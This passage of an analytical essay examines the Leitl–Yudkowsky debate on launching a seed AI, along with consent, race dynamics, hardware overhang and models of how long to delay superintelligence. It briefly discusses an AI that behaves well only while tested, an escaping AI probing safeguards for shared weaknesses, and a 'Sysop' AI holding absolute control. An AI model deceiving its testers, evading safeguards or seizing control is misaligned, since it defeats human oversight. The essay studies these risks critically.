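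Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. For example, each person could assume that their own estimate of the action's value is the highest in the group, and lower it to correct for that. In one version of the model, a person acting alone should go ahead on any estimate above zero, but each of four people should go ahead only if their estimate is at least as large as the typical error. A much cruder rule, letting only the tallest person decide, works almost as well, because height is unrelated to optimism.

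This reasoning gave Yudkowsky some cause for doubt in 2002. Leitl thought that about two people in the world publicly advocated what Yudkowsky was trying to do, and someone with so little public support should suspect that he has overestimated his project. But hardly anyone else had considered the question, so most people's silence was only weak evidence that he was wrong.

The LessWrong essay *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted alone have often done a lot of good. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who helped slaves escape, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 dismissed a warning of American missiles as a false alarm. The essay adds that people already feel strong pressure to conform. Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle might not have improved history overall, and give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked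 the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Several commenters on the essay reply that technology now lets one actor do something global and irreversible. That seems a good reason to treat a launch differently. Petrov is also an odd example for a builder to use, since he is famous for declining to help start a nuclear war that nobody could have stopped.

The formula also helps answer Smigrodzki's complaint that Leitl was protesting against projects he thought hopeless. Leitl wrote that if he had thought the projects had a chance, he would have used plastic explosive instead of words, but he feared that their ideas would motivate more capable people.

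His answer is consistent. Persuading others that building a seed AI is a duty increases the number of people who might try, and probably makes each of them more likely to misjudge the danger. Both effects raise the chance that somebody launches one, even if the persuader never writes a working program. But the answer changes the accusation against Yudkowsky, because in practice Leitl was objecting less to a launch than to encouraging one.

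### Who would have to agree?

A vote can stop the most optimistic person from deciding for everyone. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975. As a model for AI, Leitl had in mind the later rules for this research, because both fields needed trained experts, large facilities and specific supplies.

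It isn't obvious who should vote on a Singularity. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to carry out a project leaves out people who could have become able to but decided the project was a bad idea. In AI this bias would be severe, because a vote among the leading companies would exclude nearly everyone who had considered building superintelligence and refused. It would also exclude almost everyone whose life was at stake.

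Häggström considers whether AI companies need informed consent from each person they put at risk, as doctors do from their patients. He discusses the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's point that giving everyone a veto would stop almost every large project, but without one, some people bear risks they haven't consented to. A veto also reverses the unilateralist's curse, since the most pessimistic person can block a project that would have been good for everyone. Häggström concludes that individual consent is the wrong standard, but that the companies still need democratic consent. He thinks this would take elections in which the risks of AI were a central issue and voters understood them.

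People have risked everything without consent before. In the 1940s some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them investigated and found it very unlikely, but their report still called further work on the subject "highly desirable". When the army tested the bomb in July 1945, the people in charge didn't yet know that the atmosphere couldn't ignite, and they hadn't asked the rest of the world.

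The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is the best-known attempt to set conditions for allowing superintelligence to be built. It calls for a ban on development until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement's launch on 22 October 2025; Steve Bannon also signed it. In 2026 the institute listed 134,015 signatures.

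Requiring both conditions partly answers Yudkowsky's point about majorities, because scientists would have to consider the machine safe and the public would have to want it. Leitl wanted to wait until people were less vulnerable, while the Statement calls for waiting until the AI is safe. Neither of the Statement's conditions depends on whether a Singularity would occur naturally, so someone could sign it without taking a side in the 2002 dispute.

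The evidence about public opinion is fairly strong but comes from campaigners. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports an American poll by the Future of Life Institute, in which 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but the poll doesn't support that, since a person can want regulation and still want to win the race.

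*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats the Statement's two conditions and also opposes AI that can improve itself autonomously, which would rule out Yudkowsky's seed AI. In its poll of 1,004 likely American voters, 69 per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. These polls make it hard to claim that the American public has consented to a launch. They did not cover the rest of the world, where about 96 per cent of the people who would bear the risk live.

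### A power nobody could resist

Even an AI with good values might be objectionable because of how it enforced them. Yudkowsky once described a "Sysop Scenario", in which an AI controls the hardware that everyone depends on and can make a harmful act impossible, much as an operating system refuses a program's forbidden request. Leitl objected mainly to the enforcement, not to the exact rules. He called absolute control "intrinsically evil", whatever kind of deity exercised it. He also thought that fixed rules would lead to stagnation.

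Yudkowsky asked whether the laws of physics were intrinsically evil. He saw no moral difference between making it impossible to fire a gun at someone and threatening the gunman with prison, except that prevention worked better and caused less fear. He argued that people already try to abolish slavery by law, so it would be strange if abolishing it completely were worse. He agreed that altering people's thoughts would be "entirely evil". He said that Leitl had confused Friendly AI with one speculation about what such an AI might do.

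The slavery example is a good reply to the claim that absolute enforcement is always evil, but it supports Leitl equally well if the rule being enforced is bad. In the 1850s American law required the return of escaped slaves, and Tubman could break that law because nobody could enforce it perfectly. An AI that perfectly enforced the laws of the time would have made every escape impossible. Perfect enforcement makes good rules more valuable and bad ones more harmful, and it removes a way of discovering that a rule is bad. So Leitl made a better argument when he said he didn't want to see "a manmade god make a moral error of any magnitude".

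Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, adds that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and the people they rule have comparable minds. Citizens can vote out a minister whose excuses they see through. But they might not be able to tell whether a far more intelligent ruler had good reasons for its actions, and under absolute enforcement they couldn't resist it even if they decided it had none.

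Leitl's own proposal also needed enforcement, because he wanted governments to track hardware purchases and competent AI researchers. Smigrodzki doubted that any ban would hold without worldwide surveillance and political unification. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty that might last for decades. It concedes that the treaty would create some openings for authoritarian power, but considers them less dangerous than the present course. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except its favourite. These are serious drawbacks, but people can evade, amend or repeal a treaty, so Leitl could support one and still object to absolute control.

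### Who has to prove what?

When Yudkowsky questioned Leitl's moral views, Leitl answered that he didn't have to prove anything. He told Yudkowsky "the ball is strictly in your court", because Yudkowsky was trying to change all the rules, which Leitl considered extremely dangerous. Yudkowsky declined to play "burden-of-proof tennis". He wrote that he could just as easily say Leitl had to justify proposing a regulation where none existed.

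Several later writers side with Leitl. Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a system. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) objects that most discussion of how to make AI safe assumes that people should build human-level AI. It appeals to the precautionary principle, roughly that a lack of proof is no excuse for ignoring a possible catastrophe. But if Yudkowsky was right that holding back could also end in extinction, the principle counts against both choices.

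Whoever has to prove that superintelligence is dangerous, or that it is safe, will probably fail. Nielsen explains why danger is hard to prove. If a person can describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it didn't take superhuman intelligence. A convincing warning would probably lead people to prevent the disaster, and most people who could describe a workable route would be wise not to publish it. Proving that a system is safe is just as hard. Häggström points out that no finite set of tests can cover every situation an AI will meet, and that a clever enough AI could behave well only while people were testing it. Requiring builders to prove safety would therefore probably prevent any launch for a very long time, while requiring critics to prove danger would probably let anyone launch at once.

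We can settle part of the quarrel by separating launching an explosion from banning other people's research. The builder should have to justify the launch, because everyone else would bear the risk and nobody could reverse a mistake. But a ban restricts people who may have done nothing dangerous, so its supporters should have to justify it. Leitl wanted a ban as well as wanting Yudkowsky to stop, so he had to justify the ban himself. On 9 June he said only that he would address enforcement "in due time".

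## Could a deliberate launch be safer than waiting?

By 2001 Yudkowsky accepted that launching a seed AI might kill everyone. He still wanted to build one because he thought waiting was more dangerous. People might destroy themselves with another technology first, or someone less careful might launch an AI. If he was right, a person could share all of Leitl's fears about a hard-edged Singularity and still have good reason to start one.

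### The race against nanotechnology

When he wrote *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky worried most about nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, including weapons and perhaps copies of themselves. He expected nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world if nobody intervened. He thought they would lack the built-in limits that made nuclear war unlikely.

He estimated that, at the current rate of progress, nanotechnology would arrive in about 2010, AI in about 2020 and uploading in about 2040. AI would be ten years too late, but he thought investment could speed it up fairly easily, so he set a target of 2010 and preferred 2005. Uploading, Leitl's preferred solution, was thirty years behind nanotechnology and much harder to speed up.

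Yudkowsky felt there was too little time to choose between kinds of Singularity. In March 1999 den Otter, another member of the Extropians list, quoted a message in which Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of survival. Den Otter thought he was overestimating the danger from "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people" and underestimating the danger from minds far beyond our own. That August Yudkowsky told Leitl that a seed AI with access to a nanotechnology lab could finish everything "before anyone has time to panic". Leitl had expected a period of turmoil, and Yudkowsky saw the hard edge as an advantage because it offered a way to avoid one.

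Part of his case doesn't depend on his dates. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argued that AI should come before nanotechnology, because a successful AI would make nanotechnology safer, while successful nanotechnology would do much less to make AI safer. Bostrom made the same point in 2002, in a passage quoted in *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He added that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually anyway.

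Suppose that AI has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that nanotechnology has a 50 per cent chance if people face it alone but only 5 per cent if a friendly AI helps them. If AI comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, it is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent. AI should come first even if it is much more dangerous than this. If its risk is 60 per cent, the chance of surviving both is 38 per cent with AI first and 20 per cent with nanotechnology first.

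But these sums hold only if AI stays equally dangerous however long people wait. If waiting cut the AI risk from 60 to 10 per cent, letting nanotechnology come first would give a 45 per cent chance of survival, which is better than 38 per cent. The argument for launching first therefore depends on whether people can make AI safer in the meantime. Leitl thought they could at least make themselves less vulnerable to it.

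Yudkowsky expected a nanotechnological war before 2015, but none had occurred by 2026. The satirical post mocks the further step of multiplying a tiny chance of success by an enormous number of future lives. It claims at least a one in 10⁴⁸ chance of building friendly AI and asks for $1 million a year. This is a fair warning about such reasoning, but Yudkowsky's main comparison used ordinary percentages, so it needs a different answer.

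### A certain risk of 20 per cent

In April 2001 Leitl asked the list's AI enthusiasts whether they habitually let their children play Russian roulette. He agreed with the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had called for people to give up certain dangerous technologies, including AI. But Leitl wanted the enthusiasts to "hold the horses until we're ready", not to abandon AI for good.

Yudkowsky replied to Leitl that nobody could remove every risk to humanity's survival, so people should try to minimise the total risk. He compared a 1 per cent chance of no risk and a 99 per cent chance of a 60 per cent risk, which gives an overall risk of 59.4 per cent, with a definite 20 per cent risk. He thought Joy would prefer the first option, because a person who finds all such risks equally intolerable will grasp at any chance of avoiding them.

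The arithmetic is correct, and people do sometimes reason in the way he described. But his conclusion relies heavily on giving restraint only a 1 per cent chance of success. If s is the chance that it succeeds, then

risk with restraint = (1 − s) × 60%

This is below 20 per cent whenever s is above two thirds. If restraint had a 70 per cent chance of working, it would carry a risk of 18 per cent and be the safer choice. The threshold also depends on how dangerous the launch is.

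| Risk from launching | Restraint is safer if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|
| 10% | 83% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 60% | 0% |

Two thirds is a demanding threshold, and a supporter of restraint can't meet it just by showing that bans sometimes work. The threshold is slightly higher for Leitl's proposal, because a delay ends with someone launching an AI. If a successful delay reduced the risk from that launch to 5 per cent, the delay would need about a 73 per cent chance of success.

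Yudkowsky also assumed that his preferred launch would definitely happen. He worked for a small institute that had no seed AI ready to run, and a faster project might have beaten it. Suppose the institute had a 10 per cent chance of being first, and the world would otherwise face the 60 per cent risk. The total risk from trying would then be 56 per cent, not 20, and restraint would be safer if it had a 7 per cent chance of working. For a project that is unlikely to be first, that low chance matters more than anything else in the comparison.

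### Where the figures came from

Yudkowsky chose the figures to illustrate a mistake in reasoning and didn't derive them from evidence. About six weeks later, in *Creating Friendly AI*, he made the same point with a 95 per cent chance of a 90 per cent risk, keeping the risk from a launch at 20 per cent. These figures raise the total for failed restraint to 85.5 per cent and the threshold to 78 per cent.

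He did have reasons for thinking that restraint would almost certainly fail. He said that Joy, in writing "we", assumed a unity that humanity doesn't have, and that if people could jointly decide not to build AI, they could more easily decide to end world hunger. Like Ames, he thought a ban would fail because computers would improve until a lone hacker in a basement could build AI. The most advanced AI still needs far more computing power than a lone hacker has, so the chance of successful restraint is probably well above 1 per cent, though nobody knows by how much.

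He also expected failed restraint to leave people worse off, because he thought a ban would cripple open academic discussion of Friendly AI, hide the remaining projects from the public, and give the lead to whoever cared least about the rules. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that this can happen. He worried that a slowdown would hold back nonprofits before companies, but that concern no longer applies, because by 2026 companies were far ahead without any ban.

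The 20 per cent risk from launching had the weakest support. Yudkowsky had written a book about how a Friendly AI might work, but he had no test showing how often such a design would fail. He still had none in June 2002, when he assured Leitl that failure wasn't the default.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky had warned against choosing between futures this way when small changes in the assumptions would reverse the answer. If restraint has a 1 per cent chance of success, small changes would not reverse his comparison, because the risk from launching would have to triple before restraint became safer. But his estimate of that risk could easily have been wrong by a factor of three.

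### Should the most careful developer hurry?

AI companies have used a narrower argument that doesn't involve nanotechnology. Anthropic has described its work as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier. If a careful developer's AI has a 20 per cent chance of ending in disaster and a rival's has a 60 per cent chance, everyone is safer if the careful developer builds it first.

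In 2001 Yudkowsky predicted that making an AI Friendly would take less than a tenth of the programming effort needed to build the rest of it, so a careful project would lose very little time and could still finish first. He made an exception for a world with vast computing power, where a project that skipped the safety work would finish sooner. In that world he thought humanity might survive ten leading projects, but not a hundred.

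Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, thought caution would be a much greater disadvantage. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he predicted that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that insisted on solving it first would probably lose and have no effect on the future. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that beating other projects helps only if your own AI would turn out better. If both are right, a careful team will probably lose if it does the safety work first, and skipping that work to win would not improve the outcome.

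A careful developer could take only some precautions so that it can launch sooner. Carl Shulman wrote in the same discussion that cutting precautions to beat a more reckless rival isn't always wrong, but that people go wrong when they apply this argument in a biased way. If the careful developer has a 30 per cent chance of being first, and the risk is 20 per cent if it wins and 60 per cent if its rival wins, the total risk is 48 per cent. If dropping some precautions raises the developer's own risk to 35 per cent but its chance of being first to 60 per cent, the total falls to 45 per cent. But the rival may then drop some precautions too. If this raises the rival's risk to 80 per cent and returns the careful developer's chance of being first to 30 per cent, the total rises to 66.5 per cent. Each developer's choice was sensible given what the other was doing, but together their choices raised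 the total risk above the original 48 per cent.

Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the race to build Friendly AI*, objects that people tend to think of themselves as careful and others as reckless. If both developers in fact carry a 40 per cent risk, it makes no difference to safety who wins, and hurrying only brings the danger forward. Dai also doubts that a small team that must work quickly and in secret can check its own work, because its problem would be harder than cryptography and it would have fewer critics. Cryptographers publish their proofs so that rivals can attack them, and some widely used "provably secure" systems still turned out years later to be insecure.

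Winning the race also doesn't protect anyone unless the winner's AI can stop later ones. Yudkowsky made this point in 2001 by comparing a world with many independently built seed AIs to a deck of cards, where someone who keeps turning cards will eventually reach the ace of spades. Dai considers a more limited plan, in which the first AI destroys the specialised chips that others need, and points out that everyone would start making new chips the next day. The first AI would therefore need lasting control over what everybody else builds, the kind of power Leitl thought nobody should have.

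Someone might also race to keep an authoritarian state from winning. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* treats a victory for the good side as only second best, and doubts that it would matter much who won if the AI caused a singularity and stayed aligned with good goals. It argues that a dictator who puts people in camps because he fears revolt would no longer have any revolt to fear. This seems too optimistic, because rulers have other reasons for cruelty. But the paper is right that a national lead is worth very little if nobody can control the AI.

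Trying to win may also attract competitors. Dai mentions a report that Legg first encountered the idea of general AI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and that he co-founded DeepMind in 2010 after Yudkowsky introduced the founders to the investor Peter Thiel. One commenter objects that publicity attracted them, rather than the attempt to win, and that DeepMind's founders probably never saw the institute as a rival. The objection is reasonable, but it makes little difference to Leitl's fear in 2002 that Yudkowsky's ideas would motivate people with a better chance of succeeding, which they apparently did.

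### Idle hardware

The overhang argument favours an early start for a different reason. An overhang is a stock of computing power that nobody can yet use for advanced AI because the software doesn't exist. Suppose an AI researcher needs 1,000 chips to run. If the right software appears when there are 100,000 chips, its owners can run 100 AI researchers that day, compared with 10,000 if it appears when there are ten million chips. Starting earlier should therefore give a slower explosion.

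Yudkowsky made an early version of this argument in *Creating Friendly AI*. He thought more computing power would make AI easier to build without making it easier to build well. He also thought it would raise the maximum speed of a hard takeoff, and that enough of it might let somebody create AI by accident. He concluded that the best time to build a Friendly AI was soon after computers first became powerful enough.

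Writing for OpenAI in 2023, Sam Altman argued that the safest combination was an early arrival and a slow takeoff. He thought arriving early made a slow takeoff more likely because there would be less spare computing power.

Jones's equation, in which the speed of research is proportional to C^λ, shows roughly how much this matters. By Ho and Whitfill's figures, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about fiftyfold from 2022 to 2025. If λ is 0.5, research would initially go about seven times as fast in an explosion that began with fifty times as much computing power. The actual difference would be larger, because chips also became cheaper.

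So Altman was right that a later explosion would begin with far more hardware. But OpenAI itself was buying much of that hardware, because its early success had made the chips worth buying. In 2001 chip makers mostly served customers who had nothing to do with AI, so Yudkowsky could reasonably assume that computers would improve at the same rate whether or not AI research slowed down. By 2023 this was no longer a safe assumption, because slowing AI down would also have reduced the reason to build more chips.

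A defender of the argument can reply that companies used the new chips as they arrived, so people saw AI improve year by year and had some chance to prepare. This is a real benefit of starting early, but it doesn't remove the danger of a sudden jump, because a company can switch its chips within days from answering customers' questions to running AI researchers. If AI takes over research in 2028, every chip built before then to serve customers could make the jump larger.

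A badly designed pause could create an overhang. If governments stopped large training runs but let chip production and small-scale software research continue, developers would have much more computing power to use when the pause ended. A pause that also limited chip production would largely avoid this. The overhang argument is therefore a stronger reason to include chips in a pause than to launch an AI early.

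An early launch makes the explosion slower, but it leaves less time to learn how to control the AI and gives no reason to expect the AI to have good goals. Altman and the Yudkowsky of 1999 also wanted nearly opposite things from launching early, since Altman wanted a slower explosion and Yudkowsky hoped it would finish before anybody could panic.

### The premise Yudkowsky gave up

Within about six months of telling Leitl that failure wasn't the default, Yudkowsky decided that his own first design would have killed everyone. He described the change in two essays in September 2008.

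*My Naturalistic Awakening* traces a change in Eliezer Yudkowsky's thinking to a science fiction story he never finished. In the story, a physical effect forced certain outcomes, although it neither thought nor evolved. He had been treating human intelligence and natural selection as opposites, and this third example made him look for what all three had in common. He concluded that each one narrows the future to a small range of possibilities.

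A machine that does this needs a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and a rule for ranking the outcomes. With a different rule, the same machine will steer towards something else, however intelligent it is. In 2001 Yudkowsky had recommended Friendliness as a precaution, because he wasn't sure that a superintelligence could turn everything within reach into paperclips. He now saw that his 1997 design would have done something equally pointless, filling space with computers that had no programs to run and stored energy that had no use.

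In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Eliezer Yudkowsky looked back at his careful arguments for going ahead at full speed. He had claimed to allow for a fundamental mistake, but the possibility had never seemed real to him. He realised that even the best project available could kill everyone, because he was "not being graded on a curve". He suspected that other researchers, too, could vividly imagine a rival beating them but not their own mistake killing six billion people. He thought that only refusing to go on until he knew it was safe could have saved him.

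This doesn't refute the 2001 comparison. A 20 per cent chance of death is better than a 59.4 per cent chance, and refusing to move until you are certain is a bad rule if staying put is three times as dangerous. But the essay gives a good reason to distrust the 20 per cent estimate, which is that a person who can't quite believe in failure will probably underestimate how likely it is.

Yudkowsky therefore gave up the premise that anyone able to build a superintelligence would probably build a good one. According to Dai, Yudkowsky's original plan was to create AI as fast as possible, assuming it would have good goals by default.

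He still believed in a hard takeoff, and defended the idea against Hanson later in 2008 in the debate collected by Hanson and Yudkowsky. He also still hoped that some careful group would build Friendly AI. In Open Philanthropy's *10-27-2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said that his own institute didn't have to be the one to build it, but that the project would need to be far more concerned about safety than any existing one.

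By the time he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, he had given up that hope too, at least for anything like current techniques. Suppose any launch carries a 99 per cent risk, whoever carries it out. Restraint with a 1 per cent chance of success then gives a total risk of about 98 per cent, slightly better than launching. In 2001 he had attributed such choices to an emotional intolerance of risk. He could now make the same choice without being any more optimistic about restraint, because he thought launching was more dangerous than he had before.

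His new estimate may also be wrong. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* argues that he has made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. If a careful launch carried a 20 per cent risk, his old comparison could still be right, provided that restraint was nearly hopeless and the alternative much worse. But someone who puts the risk from AI at 10 per cent can't simply use that figure for a careful launch and keep 60 per cent for everyone else's, and if both are 10 per cent, going first is no safer.

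### The Extropians meet again

On 9 January 2026 Yudkowsky held an online debate about the future of AI with Max More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, all of whom had been active on the Extropians list around 2000. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports the discussion from the point of view of a writer in the "hardline pro-AI camp".

More emphasised the risk of not using advanced AI, since everyone alive is dying of old age and AI might prevent it. His argument resembles Yudkowsky's from 1999, except that the danger only AI can remove is ageing instead of nanotechnology. But ageing kills individuals without ending humanity, so it doesn't belong in a comparison of extinction risks like the one from 2001. Anyone who uses ageing to justify a launch has to weigh the lives of people now alive against the survival of everyone who might come later.

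Yudkowsky called Friendly AI a failed project because developers now build systems whose inner workings they can't inspect. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. He would call the policy a success if humanity survived, even if the policy started a conventional war. In 2001 he had mocked Joy for writing as though a "we" could decide such things, but he now wanted the two most powerful countries to create one by force.

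The other participants replied that today's models might only be tools for building something more transparent. They also preferred several imperfect safeguards to Yudkowsky's demand for perfect safety. If five safeguards each independently miss 20 per cent of dangerous failures, only about one failure in 3,000 gets past all five. But an AI that was trying to escape would look for a weakness they shared, and if all five missed the same failures, one in five would get through. People can repair safeguards when failures are small and come one at a time. In a hard takeoff they would have to rely on the safeguards already in place, so this defence of building AI is much stronger for someone who expects a soft takeoff.

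The strongest support for acceleration in that debate came from people whose safety plans work best if progress is gradual. The companies that could start an explosion mostly assume gradual progress too. OpenAI puts a high priority on recursive self-improvement but wants people to supervise it, and Altman argued for starting early because he hoped it would make the takeoff slower. Hardly anyone who could start an explosion now defends the kind of launch Yudkowsky described to Leitl in 1999, which would be too fast for anyone to react to.

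## How much does delay cost the living and future generations?

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, most of them from ageing and diseases that a superhuman AI might be able to cure. If it could, each year that Leitl persuaded people to wait would mean tens of millions of preventable deaths. Max More based his case for advanced AI on those deaths. How much they should count against waiting depends on whether future generations also matter, and on how much safer AI becomes during the wait.

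### Ten trillion lives a second

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, described a much larger cost of delay. Stars are now giving off energy that an advanced civilisation could use to keep people alive. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has about 10¹³ stars, and assumed that each could support 10¹⁰ people. On those figures, every second of delay in colonising the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives. If people could also live as computer programs, the loss is about 10²⁹ potential lives per second.

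Bostrom concluded from this argument that someone who counts all future lives equally should put safety before speed, even if the gain in safety is tiny. His reason is that extinction would lose the whole future, while a delay loses only a little of it. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the usable future is a billion years long, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth ten million years of delay, which is far longer than anyone proposes to delay AI.

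He reached a different answer for people who hold a "person-affecting" view, on which nobody is harmed if future people never come to exist. On that view, the loss from extinction in 2003 would have been about 40 years from each of six billion lives. That would be a terrible disaster, but comparable to other large ones, such as poverty and disease. And if some people now alive might survive long enough to benefit from advanced technology, they have a reason to want it soon.

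### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what follows if only living people count. He compares building AI to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He prefers this comparison to Leitl's, which was to letting children play Russian roulette.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability p of killing everyone, the average person can expect (1 − p) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years if p is below 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

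These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching, which is not what Leitl proposed. In a second model, therefore, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. The table shows some of the waits that maximise the average person's remaining years.

| Yearly cut in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 1% of its level | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14 years |
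| By 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| By 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| By 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits are warranted when safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very slowly, waiting achieves little, and if it improves very fast, a short wait is enough.

The short waits in this table depend on an unrealistic death rate. To get an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom assumes that one person in 40, or 2.5 per cent, dies each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8 per cent of eight billion people a year, because most people are not yet old. The model therefore makes the first few years of waiting about three times as deadly as they really are. With the actual rate in the same equations, the eight-month wait becomes about 11 years. (The true figure is a little lower, since today's population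 would die faster as it aged.)

### What one more year has to achieve

The break-even point for a one-year delay can be calculated from the following illustrative assumptions. Eight billion people are alive, and 0.8 per cent of them die each year. A successful launch gives everyone still alive another 1,400 years on average, a failed launch kills everyone at once, and the risk of failure today is 20 per cent.

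- Launching today gives the average person 0.8 × 1,400, or 1,120 years.
- Launching next year at the same risk gives one year of waiting plus 0.992 × 0.8 × 1,400, or 1,112 years in total. The wait costs 8 years per person.
- Each percentage point off the risk is worth 0.992 × 14, or about 14 years per person.

So the wait breaks even when it cuts the risk by about 0.6 of a percentage point (8/14), from 20 to 19.4 per cent. With Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 per cent, it would have to cut the risk by about 2 points to break even.

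If we count future generations as well, and a failed launch would also destroy a billion years in which eight billion people would be alive at any time, one percentage point of risk represents 8 × 10¹⁶ years of human life. Living people lose 64 billion years in total because of the wait, and starting the long future a year late loses about 6 billion more. Dividing 70 billion by 8 × 10¹⁶ gives the new break-even point, about a millionth of a percentage point.

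That figure assumes that nothing else can destroy humanity during the wait. If war, engineered diseases and other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so each year, and a successful launch would end those dangers, the wait has to cut the AI risk by 0.08 of a percentage point to be worthwhile. If their yearly chance is 5 per cent, it has to cut the AI risk by about 4 points. Yudkowsky's 2001 case for hurrying relied on the belief that such dangers were very large. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) makes the same comparison and finds that an AI risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity.

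Discounting also affects the cost of delay. If people care 3 per cent less about each year than about the one before, a life of 1,400 years is worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years. With an 80 per cent chance of success, launching today is worth 0.8 × 33, or about 26 years. Waiting a year at the same risk is worth about the same, because the year of waiting is certain and the centuries afterwards count for little. But if life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, discounting favours launching earlier, because people want the better life sooner.

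| Whose lives count, and how | Cut in risk that justifies a year's wait |
|---|---|
| Living people, all years equal | 0.6 points |
| Living people, discounted by 3% a year | about 0 |
| The same, with life twice as good after success | 1.5 points |
| Living people and a billion years of descendants | a millionth of a point |
| The same, with a 0.1% yearly risk from other dangers | 0.08 points |

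### What living people care about

Critics of the 2026 paper mostly objected to whom and what it counts. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that it leaves out future generations, although Bostrom's earlier work had made them central, and that it doesn't mention consent. He also doubts that the model describes what living people want, since most would think it mad to be asked what risk of dying in an AI disaster they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000. Jan Kulveit argued similarly, in the LessWrong comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that a count of their own healthy years captures neither.

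Another critic in that discussion, habryka, argued that if earlier generations had reasoned like this, they would have gambled everything on faint hopes of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. This seems a fair objection to using the model alone, since under the model, any gamble with more than about a 3 per cent chance of success is worth taking when there are 1,400 years to gain.

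Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view is only one component of a more plausible position, not his considered position. He added that governments act more as if they serve their present citizens than as if they serve everyone who might ever live. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity ends.

One commenter calculated how much this difference matters. In Bostrom's model, with a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, purely selfish people should wait eight months, which gives them an expected 1,120 years. If they would give up 10 per cent of those years for the sake of future generations, they should wait 11 years and could still expect about 1,008. The case for rushing therefore disappears even if people care far less about their descendants than about themselves.

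A footnote in the paper creates another difficulty by allowing p to stand for the share of people who die instead of the chance that everyone does. A launch that was certain to kill 97 per cent of humanity and gave the rest 1,400 years would then be acceptable, because the average of 42 years is more than 40, but hardly anybody would agree to it. The model also gives failure a value of zero, so nothing in it can be worse than death. Another commenter suggested that permanent servitude under whoever controlled the AI would be worse than death, and fairly likely.

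The best launch date differs even among people who care only about their own lives. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a launch and less time to wait for a safer one, so a policy that prioritized the worst off would probably launch sooner. Supporters of delay find this part of his argument the hardest to answer, because an 80-year-old is much more likely than a healthy 30-year-old to die during another ten years of research.

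### How much is infinite wealth worth?

People might gain wealth as well as longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones, whose equation for research came up earlier, at first assumes that AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction for each year that people use it. He then asks when they should stop using it.

The answer depends heavily on risk aversion, which here means how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Suppose the AI carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, people should run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times as rich, and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4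 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, they shouldn't start in either case.

In a second model, the risk comes all at once, and success can bring a singularity in which income immediately becomes infinite. The table shows the largest extinction risk that Jones's society should accept in exchange for such a singularity.

| Value of each doubling of income | Death rate unchanged | Death rate halved |
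|---|---|---|
| Almost the same as the last | 93% | 95% |
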